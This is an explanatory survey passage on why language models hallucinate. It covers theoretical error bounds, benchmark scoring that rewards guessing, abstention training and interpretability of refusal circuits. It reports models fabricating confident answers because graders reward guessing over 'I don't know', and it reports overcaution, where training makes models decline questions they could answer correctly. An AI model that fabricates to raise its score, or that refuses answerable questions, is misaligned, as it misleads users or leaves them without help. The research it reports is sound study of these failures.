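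err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, compares the model's output with real text. If T is the set of texts that the rule labels "valid", δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in T and the share of training text that does:

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

The proof treats false acceptances and false rejections separately. If the rule accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, while it appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|). Each false acceptance therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

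To bound false rejections, let B be the set of texts that the rule labels "error". Twice the rate of false rejections equals p(B), the share of real text that falls in B. The share of the model's output that falls in B is within δ of p(B). The model gives each text in B a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts in B make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. The rest of its output in B, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. Adding this bound to the one for false acceptances gives the theorem.

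The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as with a single unknown birthday. One date is valid, the other 364 are errors, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and err_iiv is 1/2. T is empty, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

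The theorem covers ordinary errors as well as fabrications, and it links each to a known cause of misclassification. Models make few spelling errors because spelling follows patterns they can learn. Other errors occur because a model is too weak to represent a pattern. A trigram model, for instance, predicts each word from the previous two, so after "was completely out of" it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that any trigram model errs at least half the time on an equal mix of sentences that begin with "She lost it" and "He lost it". A better model solves this problem, but no model can find a pattern in birthdays. Kalai and colleagues compare predicting them to labelling photographs of pets with their birthdays, where even the most advanced algorithm would keep making errors.

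### Facts that appear once

To quantify such errors, Kalai and colleagues study an idealised world of arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list of options and independently of all other questions. In the training text, the response to a question is either this answer or "I don't know", and both count as valid. Training questions and users' questions come from the same distribution.

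The bound depends on the singleton rate, sr, which is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 800 of 1,000 examples give Einstein's birthday and the other 200 each give a different person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%, even though 200 of the 201 distinct facts are singletons.

For N training examples, every learning algorithm satisfies the following bound with probability at least 99%:

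err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know". For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a million training examples, the bound is

0.200 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 13.8)/1,000 − δ ≈ 0.077 − δ

Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning algorithm with δ = 0 whose error rate, again with probability at least 99%, is at most

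sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has. The two formulas close in on 20% as the data grow:

| Training examples | Lower bound, before subtracting δ | Upper bound for the algorithm with δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With 300,000 examples, the lower bound is negative, so it does not exclude any hallucination rate. The common summary that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucination is therefore an approximation for large data sets and small δ. The 20% is an illustrative figure, not a measurement of any real training corpus.

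Singletons, the facts that appear in only one training example, indicate how much a learner has not yet seen. The share of training examples that contain a singleton, sr, is a good estimate of the chance that the next example from the same source will contain a new fact. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. To see why it works, suppose we hide one training example at random and check whether its fact appears in any of the others. The fact is missing exactly when it is a singleton, so the chance that it is missing is sr. The next example is in almost the same position as the hidden one.

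In the proof in their supplement, Kalai and colleagues then treat the woman's birthday as if it were drawn at random after training, since a model cannot depend on an answer that its training data never gave. Suppose the model's rule labels a fraction q of the dates "valid". It rejects the true date with probability 1 − q, and on average it accepts a fraction q of the wrong ones. Right and wrong dates carry equal weight in the judging task, so the misclassification rate is 1/2 whatever q is. The theorem doubles this rate, which gives an error rate close to the probability that a question is new and calls for an answer.

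The algorithm behind the upper bound memorises every answer in the training data. On a new question, it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks a date at random. It therefore makes no errors about Einstein's birthday but fabricates every time it answers a question it has not seen, and these fabrications make up the whole 20%. A user who asked only about birthdays missing from the training data would get a far higher rate.

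This also explains why adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough. Writers say this when they lack an answer, and a model that imitates them learns how often they do. But a local newspaper reporter who prints someone's birthday knows the date, so a model that faithfully imitates the reporter would give a date even if it had never seen the article.

Kalai and Vempala had already proved a similar bound, the singleton rate minus miscalibration and some small terms, for models without prompts or abstentions. The proof assumes that false claims greatly outnumber true ones, and that after training all unseen claims are, on average, equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, if half of all posts about lunches appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. The second assumption fails for people with regular habits, because a model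 can learn that someone eats the same lunch every day.

Singletons may be common even in a corpus the size of the web. Kalai and Vempala note that developers remove duplicates, and that in many collections a constant fraction of items appears once however large the collection grows. Models have also been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, which is harder to explain this way because most publications appear on several web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Limited capacity is one possible cause, since a network has to store many other kinds of information in the same parameters. If so, looking titles up in a database could help, even one built entirely from the training data.

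*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) studies the relationship experimentally. It focuses on the singleton rate and miscalibration because researchers can control both through the structure of the training data. Kalai and colleagues report that this work largely supports the theory.

### Why the bound does not make hallucination inevitable

Both theorems subtract a term, δ, for miscalibration, so they do not constrain a model whose δ is large. Calibration here means that the probabilities with which a model generates texts match the frequencies of those texts in real language. A small δ is a weak requirement because δ tests this match at only one cut-off. For example, a model that has learned nothing and gives every plausible text the same probability has δ = 0.

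Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose 60% of a model's output falls in T but only 50% of real text does. Scaling down the probabilities of all texts in T would then reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the loss under such a rescaling, so if δ is not zero, training has not reached a minimum. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning (training on graded answers). These measurements fit the theory, although they concern the choice between options A to D rather than δ itself.

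A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, and the theorem allows this because the model imitates real text poorly. Suppose real text answers a birthday question correctly 90% of the time and says "I don't know" 10% of the time. "I don't know" is the model's only response in T, so δ is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The rule wrongly rejects the correct date, which the judging task presents 45% of the time, so err_iiv is 0.45. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 2 × 0.45 − 2/364 − 0.9, which is just below zero.

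Kalai and colleagues therefore write that aligned models should not hallucinate "and hence should be poorly calibrated". Such models can still state their confidence accurately. A model that abstained on every birthday it had not learned would be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, but it could be right about 90% of the time when it told users it was 90% confident.

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Their counterexample is a system that uses a calculator and a database of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. They add that knowing one's limits can be easier for a small model. A model that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge its confidence each time.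 The theorem allows for models that abstain, but it does not establish that post-training will teach a model to abstain when it should, and most current tests reward guessing instead.

### What a learner has to assume about the truth

The bounds above concern models that imitate the distribution of text. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025) require only that the learned model rarely produce a false sentence, though they still assume that all the training data are true. Whether a learner can achieve this depends on whether it must pick its model from a fixed family, as when a developer commits to one neural network design, and on what it can assume about the truth.

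With a fixed family and no assumptions about the truth, learning can fail even if the family has only two models. In the proof, statements are numbers between 0 and 1. One model generates numbers from the lower half and the other from the upper half. In one possible world, every number in the lower half is true, along with a large finite set of isolated numbers in the upper half. In the other world, the halves are swapped. Half the training data come from each half of the range, so unless a number repeats, the data look the same in both worlds. In each world, one model never errs and the other errs with probability 1, but any learner picks the wrong model more than a third of the time in at least one of the worlds. More data do not help, because for any amount of data, the set of isolated truths can be large enough that repeats remain unlikely.

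The family in this example has no model that abstains. If "I don't know" always counted as valid, adding a model that always outputs it would give the learner a safe but useless choice.

A learner that can build any model also has a safe choice, which is to repeat its training data. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues require the learned model to be at least as informative as the source of the data, for example by placing as much probability on statements outside the training set. They prove that a learner can produce a model that is this informative and has a low error rate if it knows a class of candidate sets of facts that includes the real one and has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest group of statements for which every combination of true and false appears among the candidates. The learner discards every candidate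 that conflicts with the training data. Then it picks the most informative model among those with an error rate below ε under every remaining candidate.

The statement "water is liquid at t °C at sea level" gives a simple example. If the learner knows that the values of t that make it true form an unbroken range, the VC dimension is 2. A learner that has read that water is liquid at 5 °C and at 80 °C can safely assert the same of 40 °C, because every range that contains 5 and 80 contains 40. It should not assert anything about 95 °C. The birthdays of m people have a VC dimension of m, because any combination of one claim per person could be true. Knowing some birthdays doesn't rule out any date for the others.

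For a VC dimension of d and a permitted failure probability of η, the number of examples that suffices is of the order of

(d · log(1/ε) + log(1/η)) / ε

For some classes, at least about d/ε examples are necessary. But with too few examples, this learner becomes less informative while staying just as truthful, because the real set of facts always survives the elimination. A stricter learner that asserted only what all the surviving candidates share would never err. Both guarantees depend on the real set of facts being in the class, which true training examples alone cannot confirm. Wu and colleagues describe their method as computationally inefficient and their contribution as mainly conceptual.

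### Validity against breadth

A related line of work does without probability and goes back to a game that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. An adversary picks one language from a known list and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, so that each member eventually appears. A language here is any set of strings, and can be thought of as the true statements in one possible world. In Gold's version, the learner must eventually settle on the right language. Dana Angluin later characterised the few lists for which this is possible.

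Kleinberg and Mullainathan set an easier task in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). From some point on, the learner must output only new members of the adversary's language, but it need not identify that language. They proved this is possible for every list of infinite languages L₁, L₂, L₃, ….

One list of possible languages contains the set of all whole numbers and, for each number i, the set of all whole numbers except i. Identifying the right language from this list is impossible because no finite number of examples settles whether some number is missing. A learner that has not yet seen 17, for instance, cannot tell whether 17 is missing or will come later. Generation is still easy, since a learner that outputs ever larger numbers will output the missing one at most once.

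Such a learner is valid in the end but may leave out much of the language. According to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm can have this fault because it keeps moving to more restrictive sets and may end up generating a very narrow part of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that if a list does not allow identification, no algorithm in a large class can eventually generate the whole language without also generating invalid strings. The class contains every algorithm for which a program can decide whether a given string is among its possible outputs. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently obtained similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. A follow-up, *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), concludes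 that the tension between validity and breadth exists under every formal notion of breadth in the earlier work.

These results apply when the learner must achieve complete or nearly complete breadth. Kleinberg and Wei relax this requirement in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) and show that an algorithm can be valid in the limit and still cover a positive fraction of the language. In the example with one missing number, a learner could offer all numbers above t after seeing t examples. Once t reaches the missing number, everything the learner offers is valid, and it leaves out only finitely many members of the language.

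Requiring the learner to keep producing new strings prevents it from staying silent, as a coverage requirement would. But validity in the limit is weaker than the safety property, because the learner may first output any finite number of falsehoods and receives no signal when it has made its last one.

### Detectors need examples of errors

A developer might try to train a separate program to detect hallucinations. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study this in the same kind of game in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. The detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the model can generate a given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether everything the model can generate is true. They prove that a detector can do this from true examples alone if and only if the list of possible worlds allows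 identification.

A learner that eventually identifies the right language can detect falsehoods by comparing more and more of the model's outputs with that language. Conversely, a learner with a working detector can identify the right language. It runs the detector on each language in the list as if that language were a model's output, which eventually reveals whether the language contains any falsehoods. The training examples eventually reveal whether it omits any truths. The first language that passes both checks is the right one.

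The list of number sets shows how a detector fails. Suppose the model can generate every whole number. The adversary withholds 1 and reveals the other numbers in order until the detector flags the model as hallucinating. If the detector never does, it is wrong when the true set lacks 1. If it does, the adversary reveals 1, withholds the next number not yet shown, and repeats the process. If this goes on forever, every number appears, so the model never hallucinates, yet the detector flags it infinitely often.

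Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a list of languages in which the i-th contains all multiples of i. They mistakenly say that no detector exists for this list. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals i, which identifies the language, so by their theorem a detector does exist. The error does not affect the theorem.

Detection becomes possible for every list if the adversary must eventually present every statement, correctly labelled true or false. The detector can classify the model as sound until it receives a statement labelled false that the model can generate. Karbasi and colleagues see this result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, which identifies some of a model's bad answers. Real feedback covers only a finite sample, though, and labellers make mistakes. Even in the idealised game, finding no error so far does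 not rule out finding one at the next label.

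## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

In post-training, developers score a model's responses and adjust the model so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Whether it learns to say "I don't know" depends on how that response scores compared with a guess, and under most scoring rules the guess scores higher. A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. Models trained with such penalties make far fewer errors, although some also stop answering questions they would have got right.

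### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and a model's best answer has probability q of being right. Guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because some response must be right and so at least one guess has a positive chance. A model that invents a birthday for everyone whose birthday it has not learned will score about one point per 365 questions, while a model that abstains will score zero.

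They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user chats from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user, which would cover "I don't know", but a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and decide which model to release, so these grading rules influence models even if nobody trains on the benchmarks.

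### The correctness threshold

Now let a wrong answer score −L, while a right answer still scores 1 and an abstention 0. On average, answering earns

q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero exactly when

q > L/(1 + L) = t

The value t is the correctness threshold. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error.

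A tiny penalty L for wrong answers is enough to discourage some fabrications. A guess at an unlisted birthday is right with probability 1/365, so abstaining is better for any L above 1/364. But if a question has only two possible answers, both equally likely, L must exceed 1.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, show how much the penalty matters. Kalai and colleagues compare o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, with GPT-5-thinking-mini:

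| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| A program that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores two points higher out of a hundred. It also gives 49 more wrong answers per hundred questions, so any penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04, puts the newer model ahead. At L = 1, however, even the newer model scores lower than the program that always abstains, because more than half of the answers it gives are wrong.

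The older model's lead does not mean that it has more knowledge. In a similar comparison, Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate also rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its additional answers were right, so abstaining had been sensible, yet a short instruction in the prompt was enough to stop most of it.

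### Telling the model the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are questions that state how they will be scored. In February 2026 they tested this on four leading models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know".

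When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). The table gives average scores without the safeguard, then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
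|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The gain in the middle column comes from a different technique. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for that condition the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

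At penalties of 3 and 9, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so a program that always abstained would have outscored all four. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they remained overconfident.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They told 11 frontier models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. At the 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, and one that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question. On school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. These results may differ from those on SimpleQA because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, and a model may detect a missing fact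 more easily than a mistake in its own reasoning. Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot override training that rewarded any answer over none, and that developers need to change the training.

### Training a model to abstain

Training usually starts with supervised examples, which pair questions with the responses the model should give. The developer first has to find out what the model does not know. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) samples 256 responses to each training question, replaces the answer in the training data with "I don't know" if none is right, and then trains the model on the resulting data. This teaches the model to abstain but can make it too cautious. On average over four benchmarks, it cut the error rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, from 61.4% to 11.3%, but the rate of right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.8%.

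The survey by Wen and colleagues reports the same tendency to refuse wrongly in other work. It also cites evidence that supervised training on facts missing from pretraining makes hallucination more likely, which is a reason to label questions about those facts "I don't know" instead of supplying the answer. Researchers disagree about whether abstention learned in one subject carries over to others.

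Reinforcement learning lets the model's own attempts determine when it should abstain. The method that Wei and colleagues use, called GRPO, repeats these steps:

1. The model generates a group of responses to one question.
2. A grader gives each response +1 if it is right, 0 if it abstains and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are.
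4. Training makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

Suppose the model can't answer a question, and a group of its responses contains one abstention and one invented answer. The abstention scores 0 and the invented answer scores −1, so the model learns to abstain. If abstentions also scored −1, the two would tie and the model would learn nothing from the comparison. On a question the model can answer, a group might contain one abstention and several right answers. The abstention then scores below the group's average, so the model learns to answer.

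Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. On a benchmark that let it consult retrieved documents, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without documents, averaged over four benchmarks, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% while accuracy barely changed, from 32.1% to 31.0%. Training with only two outcomes gave the highest accuracy, 36.7%, but all the remaining responses were wrong.

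The reward for abstaining determines how likely an answer must be to be right before a model should give it. If right and wrong answers score +1 and −1 and an abstention scores r, answering has the higher expected score when q, the probability that the answer is right, is above (1 + r)/2. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied r while training two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B, on about 8,000 examples. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The last two columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

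| Reward r | Implied threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The first row matches the threshold's prediction. Each question has four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and at r = −0.5 abstaining is never better than guessing. In the last row, Qwen gives about a fifth fewer right answers and nearly three quarters fewer wrong ones, whereas Granite stops answering altogether. The test set had only about 100 questions, so an observed error rate of 10% could reflect a true rate from about 5% to 18%.

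Reinforcement learning cannot reward a response that the model never produces. Granite almost never abstained on open-ended mathematics problems before training, and never did after training with r = −0.25. Jha and colleagues therefore tried supervised training first, with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30% of the medical questions. This taught Granite the phrase but apparently not when to use it. After further training with r = 0, it abstained on 73% of the medical questions, but only 48% of its remaining answers were right, about the same as the untrained model's 47%. An abstention rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can recognise what it does not know.

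### How training on solvable problems erodes abstention

Developers now improve reasoning by having models attempt large numbers of mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. Every such problem has an answer, so "I don't know" never earns a reward.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement finetuning to train four small models on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on questions without a determinate answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training.

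To fix this, the researchers used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to turn solvable problems into unsolvable ones, for example by deleting a necessary fact. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number given that the rest average 35 7/17. Deleting the words "starting from 1" makes the problem unsolvable because many answers then fit. Given the altered version, a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, while a model trained partly on altered problems replied that it did not know.

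Replacing 10% of the training problems with altered ones restored most of the lost caution, and in some cases raised it far above the original level. The table compares ordinary training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Declines unanswerable word problems | Declines unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
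| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The smallest model barely improved until altered problems made up 30% of its training. Larger shares also reduced accuracy more. With half the problems altered, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

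The evaluation did not test whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could answer, because all its answerable questions were mathematical. This limits what can be concluded from the factual results, which look impressive because the altered training problems were all mathematical too. The reward also gives a point for declining an altered problem but nothing for declining a solvable one that the model cannot solve. Training therefore encourages the model to notice missing information, but guessing is still the better choice when the model merely lacks the knowledge or skill.

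### Learning to refuse everything

Too high a penalty can make a model over-abstain, declining questions it could answer correctly. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with several values of the penalty, L. At L = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but later learned to answer most of them. At L = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. When they trained a larger model on harder mathematics, raising L from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it also cut right answers from about 89% to 63%.

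*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can get stuck nearly always abstaining. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question. The reward changes the model's tendency to answer in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 1/2 and almost zero when the model nearly always abstains. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but its pull back toward that model is proportional to the same factor, so it fades too.

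Problems start when the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points overall. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so learning to abstain on hard ones also makes it abstain on easy ones. The average reward still rises towards zero, so a developer who tracks only that number sees steady improvement.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering, across 500 easier questions, fell from almost 1 to below 1%. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and declined to answer for about 6,000 steps before it began answering again. The researchers chose the training mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, so these results do not show how often ordinary training fails this way.

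Other researchers adjust the reward to prevent such failures. *KARL* (2026) adapts the reward to the boundary of what the model knows, because once every response in a group is an abstention, all scores are equal and learning stops. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the model could probably answer, and changes that reward during training if the model abstains too much or too little.

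Che and colleagues instead remove the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and reports a probability c that its answer is right. Its score is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term rewards accurate confidence, and the first term rewards right answers. The weight α has to be above 1, since with no reward for correctness a model could gain points by getting hard questions reliably wrong and reporting low confidence. After training, software returns the answer only if c is above the threshold. In the smaller model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The experiment read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it did not test whether the model could state it accurately in words.

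### Following a threshold set by the user

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, because a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong quiz answer. Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, but early attempts to train a single model to follow a confidence threshold in the prompt had little success. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces much of the difficulty to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

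If half the responses in a group abstain and half are wrong, L = 1 gives scores of 0 and −1, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1. With L = 9, the scores are 0 and −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are again +1 and −1 and the larger penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare. Che and colleagues show that when answers are rare, the same division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1, which moves the threshold to 50% whatever the developer intended.

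He and colleagues leave out the division. They also shrink all the scores for high thresholds as training proceeds, because a threshold near 100% requires an enormous penalty that would otherwise dominate the training. When the prompt asked for 90% accuracy instead of 10%, their 4-billion-parameter model's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%. The average accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% requested.

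### Wrong answers that the reward permits

If a model knew its exact chance of being right and answered only when that chance was above the threshold t, at least a fraction t of its answers would be right on average. He and colleagues describe this as "idealized behavior, not an empirical guarantee", because a trained model may misjudge its chances or fail to follow the rule. Even the ideal model may get up to a fraction 1 − t of its answers wrong, which is 10,000 in a million with a penalty of 99. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of zero on a set of hard mathematics problems at t = 1. No finite penalty produces that threshold, and a model can always meet it by declining to answer every question.

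A high threshold does not ensure that an answer rests on evidence. Suppose a user asks whether a woman with no recorded birthday was born on a Tuesday. "No" is right with probability 6/7 (about 86%). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, so "No" is the best-scoring response even though the system has no information about her. That answer still violates the ban on fabrication, which requires a valid way to settle the question.

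Training also acts only on the responses that the model produces during training. Jha and colleagues generated eight responses per question. If a model fabricates an answer to a question once in 10,000 attempts, less than 0.1% of groups of eight will include a fabrication, and the grader will have no fabrication to penalise in the rest. Training doesn't directly correct answers to questions unlike those in the training set, so any effect on them depends on how well the model generalises.

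Asking a model again whenever it abstains can make a rare fabrication common. Mohamadi and colleagues used this method to raise one model's accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5% on logic puzzles that all had solutions. But if a model fabricates an unlisted birthday in 1% of its attempts and otherwise abstains, software that asks up to ten times until it gets an answer will return a fabricated date about 10% of the time.

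## Deciding at answer time when to abstain

Besides training the model, a developer can add a gate, a component that examines each answer before the user sees it and replaces doubtful ones with "I don't know". A gate needs a signal that tends to differ between fabricated and well-founded answers, and a threshold at which to act on it. Researchers have found such signals inside models and in their outputs, and statistical methods can use any of them to guarantee a limit on the average error rate. But every known signal misses some fabrications, and the guaranteed limit is never zero.

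### How a familiar name switches off refusal

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, answer or decline a question about a person. They studied features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, so the model declines unless another signal overrides them.

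When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened the same features during the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

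The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the known-person and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The model also declined, without any intervention, to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

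This explanation is incomplete. Strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much larger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect.

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. One feature in the smallest Gemma model responded to unfamiliar items, such as the nonexistent player "Wilson Brown" and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening it made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening a feature that responded to familiar ones made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss.

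These features, found in the base model, also controlled refusals in the chat version, which suggests that post-training uses a recognition mechanism built during pretraining. In the experiment, an item counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, so a player could count as known even if the model had never learned his birthday. A system that used this signal alone to decide when to abstain would not stop the model from inventing that birthday.

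### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, ask why models answer unanswerable questions even when their internal activity contains signs that they should not. Before a model picks its first token, it gives every token a raw score. The researchers separated tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure", from all the others. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is then

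Δ(x) = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model did next.

The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 3,000 questions from three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions included ones with no definite answer, reading questions whose passage lacked the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

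To find what produces the margin, Nguyen and colleagues tested the model's components. Each layer of a model contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The researchers gave every head and block an adjustable switch and followed three steps:

1. Train the switches to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
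2. Continue the training with added pressure to turn every switch on. A component that stays off anyway promotes abstention.
3. Go back to the result of step 1 and continue with added pressure to turn every switch off. A component that stays on anyway promotes answering.

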